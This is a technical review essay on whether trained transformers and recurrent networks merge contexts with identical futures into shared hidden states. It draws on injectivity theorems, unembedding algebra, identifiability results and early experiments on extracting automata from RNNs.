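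A transformer can reach the lowest possible loss without its layers at each position holding everything relevant to the future. Shai and colleagues hypothesise that the layers do hold all of this information. Suppose the training data are the sequences ACCA and BCCB, each half the time. After AC or BC, the next token is always C, so position 2 can ignore position 1. Position 3 can then get the first token directly from position 1 and use it to predict the fourth. This transformer has the lowest possible loss, but its vectors at position 2 are the same for AC and BC at every layer, even though the two contexts have different futures. Whether trained transformers store this information at each position anyway is therefore an empirical question.

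The loss also does not determine how a network stores this information. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts a source that emits two coin flips and then their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). Its hidden states do not encode the belief state linearly.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) states that a transformer has "no inherent pressure to compress sequence history" into one summary, because attention can look back without restriction. Teoh and colleagues make the same point, and respond by also training the network so that its next hidden state is predictable from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both this prediction and the next-token predictions are exact, the hidden state is sufficient for predicting the whole future.

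### Optimal predictors that lack a belief state

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can predict the next token exactly even if its final vector lacks some of the information needed to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. The paper uses "belief state" broadly, for any vector that has all of this information.

Their Theorem 3 says that there is a distribution over sequences, and a perfect next-token predictor for it, such that the input to the predictor's output head is not a belief state. The proof is an example with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB:

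| Context | Vector given to the output head | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1) | A or B, with probability 1/2 each |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

Every predicted probability is correct, so the loss is one bit for the first token and zero for the others. But A and B share the vector (−1, 1), so that vector alone can't determine whether the sequence should continue with CA or CB. Any method that generated both remaining tokens from it would get the last one wrong half the time.

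A recurrent network could not work like this. If its state were the same after A as after B, then reading C would leave it in the same state after AC as after BC. A transformer can have different states after AC and BC because it can still attend to the first token after reading C.

Theorem 4 shows that the problem can remain even if the network has to predict several future tokens at once. The model in this theorem has a separate output for each of the next H tokens, which gives that token's probabilities. The example has four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters match after D and differ after S.

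After either D or S, each of the next two tokens is A or B with equal probability. A multi-token model predicts each position separately, so it can give D and S the same vector and still get every probability right. But the second token always matches the first after D (AA or BB) and always differs from it after S (AB or BA), so the two contexts share no two-token continuation. A model that had to predict the joint probability of both tokens would need different vectors for D and S.

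These theorems prove that such predictors exist, but not that training produces them. Hu and colleagues also probed trained networks on a task where the model reads a description of a graph with several arms, then writes the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Their probes could not fully recover the later steps of the path from an ordinary next-token transformer's hidden state. But that transformer had only learned to pick an arm at random, which is far from optimal prediction, so the result is evidence about failed training rather than about what an optimal transformer discards.

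### Why the loss does not require merging

Even for a recurrent network, the argument shows only that contexts with different futures need different states, not that contexts with the same future must share one. Shalizi and Crutchfield's proof that a sufficient summary can split causal states but not mix them explains this asymmetry. If one state covers contexts with different futures, its best prediction is an average of their distributions, which raises the loss because the entropy of an average of different distributions is higher than the average of their entropies. Splitting contexts with the same future between two states doesn't change the loss, because both states make the same prediction.

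So a network that stores the entire context can have the same loss as one that stores only the causal state. A single number is enough to do this for binary sequences. Start with h = 1/2, and after each token x update it by

h′ = (h + 2x)/3

Every context then has a different value of h, and further layers could in principle turn that value into the right predictions. For the Zero-One-Random process, the result is close to the opposite of the conjecture. The contexts 010 and 011 have the same future, since a 0 and then a 1 must follow each, but their values are 0.24 and 0.91. The context 110 has a different future, since a 1 must come next, but its value is 0.31, which is nine times closer to 0.24 than 0.91 is.

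This state is sufficient but not minimal, and a minimal state would give the same loss. An argument that models merge contexts with the same future must therefore rely on something else, such as limited width, noise in the hidden state, a penalty on large weights, or a tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions.

### Whether limited width forces merging

The most intuitive of these is width. The hidden state has a limited number of coordinates, so the network may have to discard information it doesn't need for prediction.

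The training loss requires contexts with the same future to share a state if the number of possible states is small enough. The contexts of the Zero-One-Random process fall into seven classes with different futures. A recurrent machine with exactly seven states could predict the process perfectly only by using a single state for all the contexts in each class. With eight states, it could split one class between two states and still predict perfectly.

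Real hidden states have far more room than that. With the update rule above, a single coordinate can store a context of any length in exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, but a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers still has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the vector could in principle hold the exact text of about 3,800 tokens. No trained network is likely to pack text that tightly, but width alone does not force a network to merge contexts of ordinary length.

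A residual stream that is too narrow can also make a model worse at separating contexts with different futures. Shai and colleagues expect a model with minimal loss to need at least as many residual-stream dimensions as the smallest generator of its data has states. They write that for board games or natural language, this number would exceed the width of the residual stream, so any belief states there must be compressed. A network that has to compress would do best to drop the distinctions that reduce its loss the least. These could be differences in wording that never matter, but they could also be real differences between futures that rarely matter.

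### Different contexts almost never share a vector

A theorem about transformers goes further and rules out exact merging almost entirely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length. They draw its initial parameters from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train it for any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the final parameters θ satisfy

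s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all contexts s and s′ up to the maximum length, where r is the last-layer vector at the last position. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective.

The proof has four steps:

1. For a fixed pair of contexts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the parameters, which roughly means that it is smooth enough to equal its own power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, as a curve has zero area in a plane.
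2. The distance is not zero everywhere. One can choose weights that make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the two contexts differ, and this separates them.
3. A random initialisation therefore has probability zero of giving the two contexts the same vector. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't squash a region with positive volume into a set with none, so training preserves the result.
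4. There are finitely many pairs of contexts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all of them at once.

This proof does not depend on the future, so two routes to the same street corner get different vectors with probability one, even if they have exactly the same continuations. An ordinary transformer in exact arithmetic therefore cannot be expected to merge them exactly, either at finite width or in any infinite limit. A randomly initialised network already gives them different vectors, so the fact that the vectors differ is not evidence that a network has learned anything about the future.

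The theorem doesn't settle whether the vectors are close, because it gives no lower bound on the distance between them. A distance of 10⁻³⁰ would satisfy it. The transformer for ACCA and BCCB gives AC and BC the same vector, so it belongs to the exceptional set of volume zero. A tiny random change to its weights would typically move it out of that set but leave the two vectors almost identical and the loss almost unchanged.

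*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the same proof from hidden states to output distributions. If the extension is right, a trained transformer never predicts exactly the same next-token distribution for two different contexts. Every exact equivalence class would then contain a single context, so the merging conjecture would be trivially true. The conjecture is interesting only if "same future" refers to the source of the data, or if it allows the model's predictions to differ slightly.

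Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six real models. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two vectors within 10⁻⁶ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

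We can learn little about merging from these distances, because a random sample of natural text is unlikely to contain two prompts with the same future. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found the same growth with depth in Llama-3 and Qwen models and attributes it to the vectors getting longer. After he rescaled each layer by a typical length, the smallest distances were roughly the same at all depths, so the growth isn't a sign of increasing separation.

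The paper by Nikolaou and colleagues also includes an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden-state vectors at all positions of a layer. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. Once it has recovered the first four tokens, for example, it tries candidates for the fifth until one produces the observed fifth vector. This shows that each vector identifies its own token given the text before it, but not that a whole prompt can practically be read out of the last vector alone, even though the theorem implies that the last vector determines the prompt.

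Von Strauss's measurements are more informative about closeness. He divided the distance between two prompts' vectors by the number of positions at which their tokens differ. The lowest ratios fell as prompts became longer, so in long contexts some differences in the text barely change the vector. This could be because the model merges contexts whose differences don't matter, or because old details fade whether or not they matter. Von Strauss did not sort the prompts by their futures, so his results can't distinguish between these explanations. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, the rescaled distances showed no steady trend during training.

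He did find exact collisions after rounding the models' hidden states to 4 bits per number, mostly in deeper layers, but none at 8 bits. Low precision can therefore merge contexts in practice that, by the theorem, exact arithmetic would keep distinct. Which contexts merge first would depend on the geometry of the hidden states, which the injectivity theorem does not describe. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), hidden states retain the prompt, but how the recoverable information lies relative to the directions the model uses for prediction "remains open".

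### From valid next tokens to valid continuations

Vafa and colleagues prove a guarantee about a model's outputs rather than its hidden states. They assume the data come from a deterministic automaton, such as a street map on which each valid turn leads to one particular corner. A continuation is valid if the automaton allows every token in it. The model can generate a continuation if it gives each token a nonzero probability. The model recovers the automaton if, after every valid context, it can generate all the valid continuations and no others.

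By their Proposition 2.3, a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every valid context, it gives a nonzero probability to all valid next tokens and to no others. A model that recovers the automaton meets this condition because single tokens are continuations too. For the converse, take any continuation a₁a₂…aₖ of a valid context. It is valid exactly when each token is valid after the context and the tokens before it, and the model can generate it exactly when each token has a nonzero probability at its turn. By assumption these two conditions agree at every step, so they agree for the whole continuation.

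A model whose next tokens are exactly right therefore allows the same continuations after any two contexts that lead to the same state. The contexts merge in the model's behaviour, but they don't have to merge inside the network. For example, a model could store the full text of every route, look up the current corner only when it has to predict, and still satisfy the proposition.

The guarantee also requires the model to allow exactly the valid turns in every context. If a model wrongly allows one turn at one corner, it can generate an invalid continuation after every route from which a driver can still reach that corner. A single mistake among thousands of corners barely lowers next-token accuracy, but it can make the set of continuations wrong for almost every context.

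Vafa and colleagues' version of Connect-4 gives a more extreme case. Players fill seven columns and may use any column with room left. With 1,000 rows, a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the moves so far, makes a valid next move in more than 99% of board states. If the players choose legal columns at random, the model also has the lowest possible loss on every move until the first column is full, which usually takes more than 6,500 of the game's 7,000 moves. A recurrent network could match it with one hidden state for all positions, so a network can get near-perfect next-token scores without separating any positions.

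## How next-token predictions relate to distance at the output layer

Training allows a network to store contexts with the same future in different places, but the last step before the prediction limits where it can put them. A normalisation, one matrix and a softmax turn the final hidden state into a prediction, so we can use simple algebra to work out exactly when two final states give the same prediction.

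### When two final states give the same prediction

Suppose two contexts have last-layer hidden states h and g. The network first normalises these to ĥ and ĝ. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates. LayerNorm, which Pythia models use, subtracts the average of the coordinates and then rescales. The network then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and applies the unembedding. Both steps are linear, so a single matrix W, with one row per token, can represent them.

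Under the softmax, the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits:

log [p(a) / p(b)] = z_a − z_b

Two predictions are therefore equal exactly when all these differences are equal, which means that one set of logits is the other plus a constant c:

W(ĥ − ĝ) = (c, c, …, c)

Subtracting from each column of W its average over the vocabulary removes the constant and gives the centred unembedding W̄. The condition then becomes

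W̄(ĥ − ĝ) = 0

So two normalised states with the same prediction can differ only in directions that W̄ maps to zero. Suppose three tokens have the unembedding rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The state (1, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the state (1, −1) gives 0, −1 and −2. The second coordinate adds the same amount to every logit, so both states give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, even though they are at right angles.

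In real models, W̄ ignores very few directions, if any. In Llama-3.1-8B, W̄ has 128,256 rows but only 4,096 columns, so it ignores a direction only if the vectors of all 128,256 tokens have the same component along it. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, computed how strongly W̄ amplifies each direction in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. W̄ nearly ignores two of the 4,096 directions in Qwen3-8B and three of the 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B, but none in the other eight models. In those eight, contexts with exactly the same predicted distribution must have exactly the same normalised state.

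Two contexts with exactly the same next-token prediction therefore have the same normalized hidden state ĥ at the very end of the network, whatever the lower layers do. A random unembedding of the same shape would have the same property, so it isn't a sign of learning. The unnormalized states h can still have very different lengths.

The injectivity theorem implies that different contexts almost never have exactly the same final vector. The practical question is therefore whether nearly equal predictions require nearly equal states.

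### Two models with the same predictions

We can use the same algebra to compare two models. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models in which the probability of token y after context x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the model's vector for the context just before the unembedding and g(y) is the token's unembedding vector.

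Suppose two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), both have M-dimensional vectors and give the same probabilities after every context. Their log ratios for any two tokens a and b must then agree:

(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x)

Choose M pairs of tokens, and put the difference vectors g(a) − g(b) into the columns of a matrix L and the differences g′(a) − g′(b) into L′. The M equations together say that Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so

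f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x)

The matrix in front of f′(x) doesn't depend on the context, so the same invertible linear map relates the two models' representations of every context. Roeder and colleagues call this property linear identifiability.

The proof requires L and L′ to be invertible. This requirement, called the diversity condition, means there must be M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. Language models usually have enough tokens. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000, and its smallest version has 768 dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 dimensions could not meet the condition.

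An invertible linear map preserves whether two states are equal, but it can change which states are close. For example, someone could multiply one of a trained transformer's normalisation weights by 100 and divide the matching column of the unembedding matrix by 100. Every prediction would stay the same, but two contexts that differed slightly in that coordinate would now be far apart if the distance were measured after the normalisation weights are applied.

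Measuring distances before the weights are applied avoids this problem. At that point, RMSNorm has given all states nearly the same length, so a linear map between the states of two RMSNorm models with the same predictions has to preserve the length of every state. If the contexts are varied enough, only rotations and reflections do that, and they also preserve distances. Two such models with exactly the same predictions would therefore agree on which contexts are neighbours.

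Real models never make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder and colleagues tested how far the theorem carries over by comparing four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors as correlated as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if the sets are linear transformations of each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Correlations between the models were clearly higher at the last layer than at the three earlier layers studied. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this comparison, since the four models have different widths and make different predictions, but the higher correlations are what one would expect if it held approximately.

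### When predictions are only close

Suppose a model's vocabulary is A, B and C, and its logits are 10, 0 and −10 after one context and 10, −10 and 0 after another. The probability of A is 0.99995 after both contexts, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is only 0.0005. But the logits are 14.1 apart, because B and C are ranked in opposite orders. The final states must differ enough to produce that gap, even though the gap has almost no effect on the prediction.

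*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proves that the average KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their representations are far from being linear transformations of each other.

The construction starts with a model whose token vectors all have the same length ρ. Each context's vector is closest in angle to the vector of its most likely next token. Shuffling the token vectors among their positions, and moving each group of contexts along with its token, produces the second model. Each context keeps the same most likely next token, but that token has different neighbours, so the two models rank the unlikely tokens differently. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on the top token, so their disagreement about the rest matters less.

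In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18. The context vectors did not change, and the mean canonical correlation between the two models stayed at or below 0.001.

The construction is weaker evidence against the merging claim than against the broader idea that similar predictions determine distances. In both models, contexts with the same top token form one cluster, but the models differ in which clusters are next to each other.

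Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two classifiers was large, about 1.1, so the experiment shows that equally good models can arrange their clusters differently, not that models with nearly identical predictions do so after ordinary training. They point out that language models also often have only a few plausible next tokens, which is the situation the construction relies on.

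A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the average squared distance between the two models' centred logits z and z′:

d²_logit = E ‖z(x) − z′(x)‖²

They also define a dissimilarity d_rep, which is zero exactly when one invertible linear map relates the two models as in the identifiability theorem. If the models have m dimensions and k tokens, then

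d_rep ≤ √(2m / (k − 1)) · d_logit / σ_min

Here σ_min is the smallest singular value of any matrix of difference vectors like L. It is close to zero when the difference vectors in one of these matrices have almost no component in some direction. The bound requires every such matrix to be invertible, which is a stronger form of the diversity condition.

In the simpler case of two contexts in one model, the distance between their normalised states is at most the distance between their centred logits divided by the smallest singular value of W̄. Nearly equal logits therefore force nearly equal states, as long as that singular value isn't close to zero.

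The next-token loss, however, controls the KL divergence and not the logit distance. The 2026 paper proves how the two relate when every token has a probability of at least τ in both models:

2 · KL ≤ d²_logit ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

The left side means that close logits guarantee close predictions. The right side is needed to get from a low loss to similar representations, but it is very weak. With 128,256 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,256, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 71 million. An average KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that d²_logit is below about 71,000. Real models give many tokens probabilities far lower than 1/128,256, which makes the guarantee even weaker. The paper shows that the dependence on τ can't be improved much.

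The difference also appeared in distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. On pictures of birds, a linear probe on the teacher's representation identified attributes such as crest colour with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence named the type of bird correctly 93% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher, but probes on their representations identified the attributes with only 6% accuracy, where guessing gives 3%. Probes on students trained to match the teacher's logits reached 72 to 75%. The mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.99 for these students and 0.42 for the KL students.

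These experiments used images and synthetic data, so they don't show how much language models with similar losses differ. Other studies have found linear similarity between models trained to minimise the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the course of early training, may produce this similarity. They also acknowledge that matching all the logits has a drawback, because the logits of very unlikely tokens may be mostly noise.

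### Small differences that change the prediction

If KL divergence and Euclidean distance can disagree this much, one response is to give up on Euclidean distance. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two final states should count as close if the predictions they define are close. Let A(ĥ) be the log of the softmax denominator for state ĥ. The KL divergence between the predictions from ĥ and ĝ is then

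KL = A(ĝ) − A(ĥ) − ∇A(ĥ) · (ĝ − ĥ)

This is the gap between the value of A at ĝ and a straight-line extrapolation from ĥ. The gap depends on how sharply A curves, so a step of the same length can change the prediction a lot from one state and hardly at all from another.

The point halfway between two states doesn't predict the average of their predictions, because it averages their logits rather than their probabilities. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.89, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.10, and another context swaps the two cities' probabilities. Averaging the predictions would give each city 0.45 and "the" 0.10, but the halfway point gives each city 0.33 and "the" 0.35. Park and colleagues found this pattern in a language model, where words that suit both contexts became more likely at the halfway point and words that suit only one became less likely.

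Xu measured where plain distance misleads most. One of the paper's examples is "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. If each has a probability of one half, raising the logit of "cup" by ε and lowering that of "glass" by ε gives a squared logit distance of 2ε² and a KL divergence of about ε²/2. The table compares this change, with ε = 0.5, to two others.

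| Change to the logits | Squared logit distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" up by 0.5, "glass" down by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| "cup" and "glass" both up by 5 | 50 | about 0 |
| One token up by 0.5 and another down by 0.5, each with a probability of one in a million | 0.5 | 0.0000003 |

The change with a hundred times the squared distance has no effect, because the two words already have all the probability and their ratio stays the same. The general reason is visible if one writes both measures as sums over pairs of tokens. If δ_a is the change in token a's logit and V is the number of tokens, then

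squared logit distance = (1/V) Σ (δ_a − δ_b)²

KL ≈ ½ Σ p(a) p(b) (δ_a − δ_b)²

where the approximation holds for small changes. The logit distance counts every pair of tokens equally, and almost all pairs consist of tokens that have no chance of coming next. The KL divergence gives most of its weight to pairs of likely tokens.

Xu studied the singular directions of W̄, which are perpendicular directions of the state sorted by how much W̄ amplifies them. The bottom 5% move the logits least, so a method that measures importance by distance would rank them last. In 1,024 documents per model, Xu replaced the final state's component along these directions with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length.

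In all ten models, the changes in the bottom directions moved the logits only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as the random changes did, measured by squared distance. Yet on average they changed the prediction several times as much (3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models, for example) and raised the loss several times as much. They changed the most likely token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

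Individual documents varied a lot around the averages. The bottom directions had the larger effect on the prediction in only 47 to 68% of documents, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

This is probably because choosing between tokens such as "cup" and "glass" depends heavily on these directions. The directions make up 5% of the total but account for several times that share of the squared difference between the vectors of the two most likely tokens. Much of this comes from word frequency, since likely tokens tend to be common ones. The share is 7 to 11 times as large for pairs of common tokens as for random pairs, and for the two most likely tokens in a given context it is 29 to 59% larger than for pairs of common tokens.

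A test that varied the softmax temperature supports this account. Dividing all logits by a higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, so the leading pair should matter less. At a temperature of 0.5, the bottom directions changed the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did. At 8, they changed it only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much as random changes did, about the same as their ratio of squared logit distances.

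So two contexts can look merged by distance even though the model treats them differently. If their states differ mainly in the bottom directions, they may be closer than most pairs even though one favours "cup" and the other "glass". But the KL divergence can't exceed half the squared logit distance, so states that are close enough always give similar predictions. For most of the other directions, the effect per unit of squared logit distance was within about a factor of two of the effect of random changes, so distance is a fair guide there. Xu studied only the final state, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the artificial changes may produce states that no real text would.

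### Whether trained models arrange states by prediction

The arXiv entry for Xu's paper now reports the singular-direction result, but in May 2026 it claimed that a model's size determines whether it organises its geometry for prediction. ICML's website still has the abstract of that earlier work. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* introduces a measure called Subspace PGA, which compares the distances between states at a layer with their distances within the directions that the unembedding reads. It tests whether this match is closer than the match with distances within random subspaces of the same size.

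In seven Pythia models and three from other families, the match at intermediate layers was far better than chance, with peak z-scores of 9 to 24. During training, the match gradually disappeared at late layers in models with a width of 1,024 or less, even while their loss kept improving, but it persisted in models with a width of 2,048 or more. A z-score measures how unlikely a match is to arise by chance, not how strong it is, so these results don't show that most of the geometry follows prediction.

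The abstract attributes the loss of this match in small models to a few dominant directions that moved away from those the unembedding reads. Removing the dominant directions restored the match. They had hidden what the rest of the vector contained, as also happened at some layers of Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested whether pairs of passages whose hidden states were farther apart also had a larger KL divergence between their final predictions. They used sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and measured these distances at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

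When the passages ended with different tokens, the angle between two state vectors was unrelated to the difference in their next-token predictions until roughly the last third of the layers, where a positive correlation appeared. Euclidean distance had no stable relation to that difference at any depth. Shuffling the words in the passages removed any consistent link between angles and predictions. When every passage ended with the same full stop, both angle and Euclidean distance tracked the difference in predictions increasingly well with depth. The lengths of the vectors therefore seem to carry information about the current token and its context that has little to do with what comes next.

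They also changed the direction and length of states separately. They gave the models prompts such as "Two months from March is" and replaced the direction of the last token's state with the average direction for prompts that led to another month, while keeping the length. In the late layers, this moved the prediction towards the other month. Changing only the length didn't do so at any layer.

Haim and McNamee explain this by noting that the hidden state's length multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it makes a prediction sharper or flatter without changing the ranking of the tokens. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which removes nearly all effect of the last hidden state's length. The architecture therefore guarantees that changing only the length at that point will fail. Earlier layers have no such guarantee, because a longer vector reduces the relative effect of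 later layers' updates, so the result there is a real finding.

Work that predates these measurements had already made practical use of the idea that nearby states mean similar next words. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) observed that any English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" have essentially the same distribution over the next word, even without knowing what Dickens wrote. They suspected that language models, too, are better at recognising such similarities than at predicting the next word.

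The nearest-neighbour language model runs a trained transformer over its training text and stores the vector of each context together with the word that followed. For a new context, it finds the 1,024 stored vectors at the smallest Euclidean distance. Each one adds a weight of exp(−d²) to the word stored with it, where d is its distance from the new context's vector. The model then mixes the prediction from these weights with the transformer's own prediction, in a ratio of about one to three.

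On a Wikipedia benchmark with 103 million training words, this reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training, which is a drop in loss from 2.93 to 2.78. Adding a model that only matches short sequences of identical words reduced perplexity by just 0.2, so the improvement from the neighbours did not come only from sharing their last few words with the new context.

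The result is good evidence that contexts close together in a trained model tend to have similar next words. It is weaker evidence that contexts with similar next words lie close together, which is what merging requires. The method works as long as each context has some useful neighbours, even if many other contexts with the same next-word distribution lie far away.

The choice of vector for finding neighbours also affected perplexity. On the validation text, the transformer alone scored 17.96. Finding neighbours with its final output vectors reduced this to 17.07, and using the input to the last feed-forward step instead reduced it to 16.06. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the last feed-forward step concentrates on the prediction, while the attention step before it does more to represent the context. The output-layer algebra is consistent with this explanation. Contexts with nearly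 the same output vector already get nearly the same prediction from the model, so their neighbours add less information. A slightly earlier vector can still hold differences between contexts that the final prediction leaves out, including some that matter only for later tokens.

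## Why training may merge equivalent states

The next-token loss is the same whether or not a network merges contexts with the same future. If trained networks merge them anyway, the reason must be how training finds a solution. The earliest evidence dates from around 1990, when researchers first checked which contexts small recurrent networks stored similarly after training.

### What early recurrent networks grouped together

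In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences. When he clustered the hidden states by distance, they formed groups for nouns and verbs, with subgroups such as animate nouns and transitive verbs. The network's only information about these classes was the order of the words.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, used the same type of network on an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly which contexts were equivalent. The grammar produces a string by moving between numbered nodes and emitting a letter at each move:

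| Node | Possible next letters (and the node each leads to) |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T (1), P (2) |
| 1 | S (1), X (3) |
| 2 | T (2), V (4) |
| 3 | X (2), S (5) |
| 4 | P (3), V (5) |
| 5 | end of string |

Two contexts that lead to the same node have the same full future. A network with three hidden units, trained to predict the next letter, accepted all 20,000 grammatical test strings and rejected every ungrammatical string among 130,000 random ones. Its hidden states clustered by node, whatever the latest letter was. Within each cluster, smaller differences still reflected the path taken to the node.

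A network with 15 hidden units grouped contexts less neatly. Only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each, while nodes 1, 2 and 3 had several, separated by the previous move. This extra information doesn't help prediction. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues conclude that the match between clusters and nodes is the exception, and that it appeared in the small network because three units could not encode anything more. Limited width can therefore cause merging, but that network had only three hidden units, and language models have thousands.

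In some training runs, the small three-unit network merged states that were not equivalent. Nodes 1 and 3 allow the same next letters, S and X, but have different continuations after that. The network gave them almost identical hidden states and then couldn't tell the first X in a string from the second. The next letter is X or S after TX, but T or V after TXX, so the network made worse predictions one step later.

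The training method probably contributed to this failure. Errors in these networks did not pass back to earlier steps, so nothing directly trained a hidden state to keep information for later. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, notes that the network tends to lose details of the path that don't help predict the next letter, and that extra hidden units make this less likely.

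The earlier paper also followed the clusters through training on a simpler grammar. Before training, the hidden states already clustered by the latest letter, with subclusters for the path leading to it. After 100 passes through the data, the clusters for letters with similar successors had moved closer together, and the differences between paths had almost vanished. By about 700 passes, the network had separated two uses of the letter S that lead to different futures.

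Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attribute the clusters to two opposing influences. Training pushes contexts that need similar outputs toward similar hidden states, but each letter the network reads changes the state in its own way, whether or not that letter matters for prediction.

### From clusters to automata

If hidden states form one cluster per state of a grammar, we should be able to recover the grammar from the network. *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1991) did this for small grammars. Its method, which requires no prior knowledge of the grammar, divides the space of hidden states into regions, treats each region as one state of an automaton, and follows a sample from each region to see where the next symbol leads. Marzouk describes the assumption behind such methods as a longstanding "clustering hypothesis"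 about recurrent networks trained on regular languages, the languages a finite automaton can recognise.

However, recovering the right automaton is not strong evidence of merging, because two hidden states can lie in the same region and still be far apart. Many methods also end with a minimisation step, which combines states that behave alike, so the final automaton can be small even if the network has many separate copies of each state. The number of states before minimisation is better evidence of how much the network merges them.

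Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, trained recurrent networks with 100-dimensional hidden states to predict, after each symbol, whether the string so far belonged to a given language. They used the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test languages over the letters a and b. To extract an automaton, they first built a tree with a separate state for every prefix of 300 short strings. They then merged two states if the network's predictions for them matched and their hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

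After minimisation, the automaton was correct in every run for six of the languages and in three of five runs for the seventh. But for the language that repeats "ab", which needs only two states, the automaton had many redundant states before minimisation. Many pairs of equivalent contexts therefore still had a cosine similarity below 0.99.

The redundancy tended to fall with more training. The networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the data, but for six languages the number of states before minimisation kept falling afterwards, despite some sharp increases. Merrill and Tsilivis call this "implicit merging". A general rise in cosines could reduce the count too, but it would also merge states with different futures, making the extracted automaton worse. For one of the harder languages, extracting a correct automaton took far less data after 20 passes than after two.

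Their tentative explanation is saturation. If the weights keep growing during training, each unit's output in this type of network moves toward −1 or 1, and the hidden states collect at the corners of a cube. This would make the network behave more like a finite automaton. But a cube in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners, so saturation alone doesn't explain why contexts with the same future end up at the same corner.

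### How gradient descent can merge two states

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) offers an explanation that does depend on the future. It studies the parity task, in which a network reads a string of bits and must output 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if odd. Two strings with the same parity need the same output whatever bits are then added to both, so the task has only two classes of equivalent contexts.

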